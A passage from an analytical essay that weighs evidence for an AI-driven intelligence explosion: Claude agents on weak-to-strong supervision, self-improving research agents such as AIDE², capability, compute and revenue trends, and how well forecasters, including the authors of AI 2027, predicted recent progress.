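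Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents work on the open problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two people had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

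Some systems already improve themselves in a literal sense. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that researchers use terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" for very different ambitions. One system may only revise its own answers, while another trains on data it generated or carries out AI research.

AIDE², which the start-up Weco AI announced on 14 July 2026, is one of the more ambitious AI research agents. Weco's earlier agent, AIDE, writes many candidate programs for a machine-learning task, tests them and refines the promising ones. AIDE² adds an outer loop that rewrites the agent itself, according to Jiang's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that after eight days of this, the system beat a version that experts had tuned by hand for two years.

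This is a real case of software improving the software that does research. The improvements were to the scaffold around a language model, and Ord expects such improvements to run out soon if everything else stays the same. To test that, Weco would need to compare the gains from later rounds with those from earlier ones, because one victory over human experts doesn't show whether the improvements will run out.

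Self-improving agents often stall. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that agents can edit their own code, test the variants and keep those that score better, but that they slow down or stop once they can learn nothing more from a fixed test. The Cambridge researchers and their partners have developed a method for getting past this limit. Better tests may therefore keep agents improving, but testing whether a program runs faster is much easier than testing whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

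### Capability, computing power and money

The Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic based its own index, works somewhat like a chess rating. A gain of a given number of points multiplies the odds of success on a particular benchmark by the same factor, whatever the starting score. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years, nearly twice as fast as before 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, ahead of that trend.

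Revenue and computing capacity grew quickly over the same period. The writer Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in 2026. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025.

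This makes it hard to distinguish a self-sustaining loop from one driven by investment. Suppose computing power triples every year and the index rises by 14 points every year. Each tripling might add all 14 points, with AI's help with research adding nothing, or it might add 7 points, with AI's help adding the other 7. Both explanations fit the data perfectly. Their predictions differ only for a year in which computing power stops growing, when the index would stay flat under the first explanation and rise by 7 points under the second. There has been no such year. For the same reason, Nagy and colleagues could not separate the effects of time and production on costs.

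*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence that AI itself is contributing. But the copies of Claude that help with research also run on chips that somebody has to pay for, so an acceleration can be mostly due to AI and still depend entirely on investment.

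In an intelligence explosion the pace of progress keeps rising, whereas a single doubling of the pace only puts progress on a steeper line. The two are hard to tell apart in a short record. Anthropic reports that the length of the software tasks AI can complete now doubles every four months, down from every seven. Its three example models managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. Those figures imply a doubling every 2.7 months in the first year and every 4 months in the second, which is a slowdown, though three models are far too few to establish one. A claim of lasting acceleration also needs a long record. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence isn't good enough to forecast the course of automated AI research, and that an extreme intelligence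 explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

### How the forecasters did

People can extend a trend without knowing what causes it, and in AI this has recently worked well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
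| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: AI completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics by about 2054 | September 2026 |

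Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks that anyone who had changed the leaders' six-month predictions to between six and eighteen months would have done well. He had been more bullish than most, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. He often forecast a rate halfway between the old one and the new one, but the new rate continued.

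Epoch AI found that one survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close to the actual results on most benchmarks. For FrontierMath, the forecast was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7 per cent. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

Still, the continuation premise held for these 18 months, and people who extended the recent trend in AI capabilities made better predictions than people who doubted it. Sceptics who expect AI to level off soon should explain why their reasons apply now when they didn't in 2025.

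This success is much weaker evidence about whether an explosion will happen. The trend would have continued whether AI or investors' money was driving it. Bold forecasters of spaceflight were also more accurate than cautious ones throughout the 1960s, but their forecasts for the 1980s proved badly wrong when the funding stopped. An explosion would be a sharp upward break from the trend, so a forecaster can't predict one just by extending the trend.

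*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, does predict such a break. By Todd's account, events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. That is a good reason to take its authors seriously. But in the scenario, progress becomes explosive only once AI systems take over most AI research during 2027, and the predictions that have come true so far cover only the period before that.
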